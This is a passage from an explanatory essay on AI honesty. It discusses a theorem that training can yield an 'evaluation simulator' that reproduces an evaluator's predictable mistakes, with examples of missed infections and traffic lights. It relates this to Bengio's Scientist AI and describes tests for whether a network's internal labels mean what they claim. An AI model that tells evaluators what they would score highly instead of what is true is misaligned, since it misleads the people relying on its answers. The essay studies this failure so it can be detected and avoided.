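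Friedl and colleagues call the second system an evaluation simulator. Their theorem is that training may produce one instead of an honest system if three conditions hold:

1. The training rewards the answer that the evaluator considers most likely.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training conditions but does make mistakes in some others.
3. The training has no preference among systems that perform optimally in the training conditions.

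The theorem establishes only a possibility and gives no probability. A companion result is stronger. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. For example, cultures often miss infections in patients who have already taken antibiotics. A system that could see which patients had taken antibiotics would have to answer "uninfected" for some infected patients to earn the full reward.

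These results also show that annotation has limits. Labelling every X-ray with a perfect culture result would remove the reasoning shortcuts in the training data, but the variable could still mean "a culture would be positive".

Friedl and colleagues say that their results apply to systems that aren't agents, including Scientist AI as described in the original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They are right that merely answering questions is no protection. But the theorem covers only training that meets its conditions, and the newer version of Scientist AI is meant not to meet the third. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective with a single best solution, which is the ideal Bayesian answer to every question, including questions about latent variables. If a system predicted the evaluator instead, it would score worse wherever its answers differed from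 the ideal ones.

The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the design as specified, but it shows how much depends on that requirement, which nobody has yet shown how to meet in practice. Nobody can look up the ideal answer for a latent variable. If "the patient is infected" and "a culture would be positive" explain all the records equally well, the system's prior probabilities determine which explanation it chooses. Bengio and colleagues expect it to favour factual explanations because they are simpler and cover more cases. That is plausible for infection, which also explains fevers and deaths, but the theorem's conditions don't guarantee it.

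Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system have the same set of variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. Their theorem therefore assumes correct labels, and it still does not guarantee honesty. Scientist AI has to establish both correct labels and honesty. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved the problem, since the predictor's neural network might contain beliefs that never appear in sentences.

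One way around the theorem is to reward a system for what happens inside it as well as for its answers. But researchers would first have to correctly label the internal variable that represents the system's belief about infection.

### Predicting the node on new cases

The simplest test of a label is to compare the node's value with what the label names in cases outside the training data. This test can miss a wrong label. Suppose 30% of road scenes have a red light, and another 10% have a pedestrian but no red light. A variable that means "red light or pedestrian" will agree with the label "red light" in 90% of scenes. In a sample of 20 scenes, there is a 12% chance that none will reveal the mistake. If only 1% of scenes had a pedestrian but no red light, testers would need about 300 scenes for a 95% chance of including at least one.

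It is more efficient to think of other things the node might mean and choose cases that would tell them apart. For the car, a few scenes with a pedestrian and a green light would be enough. But this works only if somebody thinks of the right alternative.

Language tests can help with this. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether a system answers consistently when testers reword a claim, translate it or ask about something it implies. For example, "There is a red light" implies "there is a traffic light". In a scene with a pedestrian and no traffic lights, the faulty car's variable would make the first sentence true and the second false. This test works only if "traffic light" has its proper meaning.

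Mila's *Yoshua Bengio* page summarises a method for verifying that a predictor's probabilities are approximately consistent without checking them all. A system could pass this test even if all its labels were wrong, just as the antibiotic network's numbers were equally consistent when used to describe a farm.

### Intervening and changing the setting

Testers can also physically make the changes described in the definition of alignment. If they switch a traffic light to red on an empty road, the "red light" node should turn on. If they put a pedestrian in front of a green light, the node should stay off. They can't infect patients, but they can change other things the "infection" node might be tracking. Adding bacteria to a laboratory dish or painting a line on the test strip would show whether the node is tracking the test result instead of the infection.

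The reverse test is to set the node by hand and watch the decision. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the road, the light is green, and the faulty car's "red light" node is on and its "pedestrian" node is off. If a tester corrects the "red light" node to off, the car will drive on.

A label that passes these tests may still fail in a new setting. The hospital could test its system in another country, during an outbreak or after a change in prescribing rules, but the testers would need a reliable way to find the right answer there. If a new strain doesn't grow in cultures, comparing the system's answers with culture results will make an honest system look wrong and an evaluation simulator look right. The hospital would need a different test, such as one that detects the strain's DNA.

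### Asking someone who hasn't seen the name

People who know a node's name tend to notice the cases that fit it. To avoid this, testers can show a second person some cases and the node's value in each, but not its name, and ask for a description. A third person uses only that description to predict the node's values in new cases. For the faulty car, a quarter of the scenes where the "red light" node is on contain no red light, so the second person has a good chance of noticing the pedestrians. The accuracy of the third person's predictions is a better measure than whether the description matches the original name, because people can use different words for the same thing or the same word for different things.

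If the second person instead chooses from a list of names, the score needs a baseline. Someone who matches ten names to ten nodes at random will get one right on average, and the same is true with a hundred names and a hundred nodes.

A language model could write the descriptions and make the predictions, which would make it practical to test thousands of nodes. But if the same model does both, it may repeat its own mistakes and confirm a wrong label. The results also need to include the share of labels that are correct, because a program can outperform others, as CausalBridge did, and still get most labels wrong.

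A high rate of correct labels may not be enough for someone who wants to contest a decision. If 90% of a network's labels are correct and the errors are independent, a decision that depends on ten nodes has only a 35% chance of having all ten labels right. It would therefore make sense to start by testing the labels on the nodes that most affect decisions.
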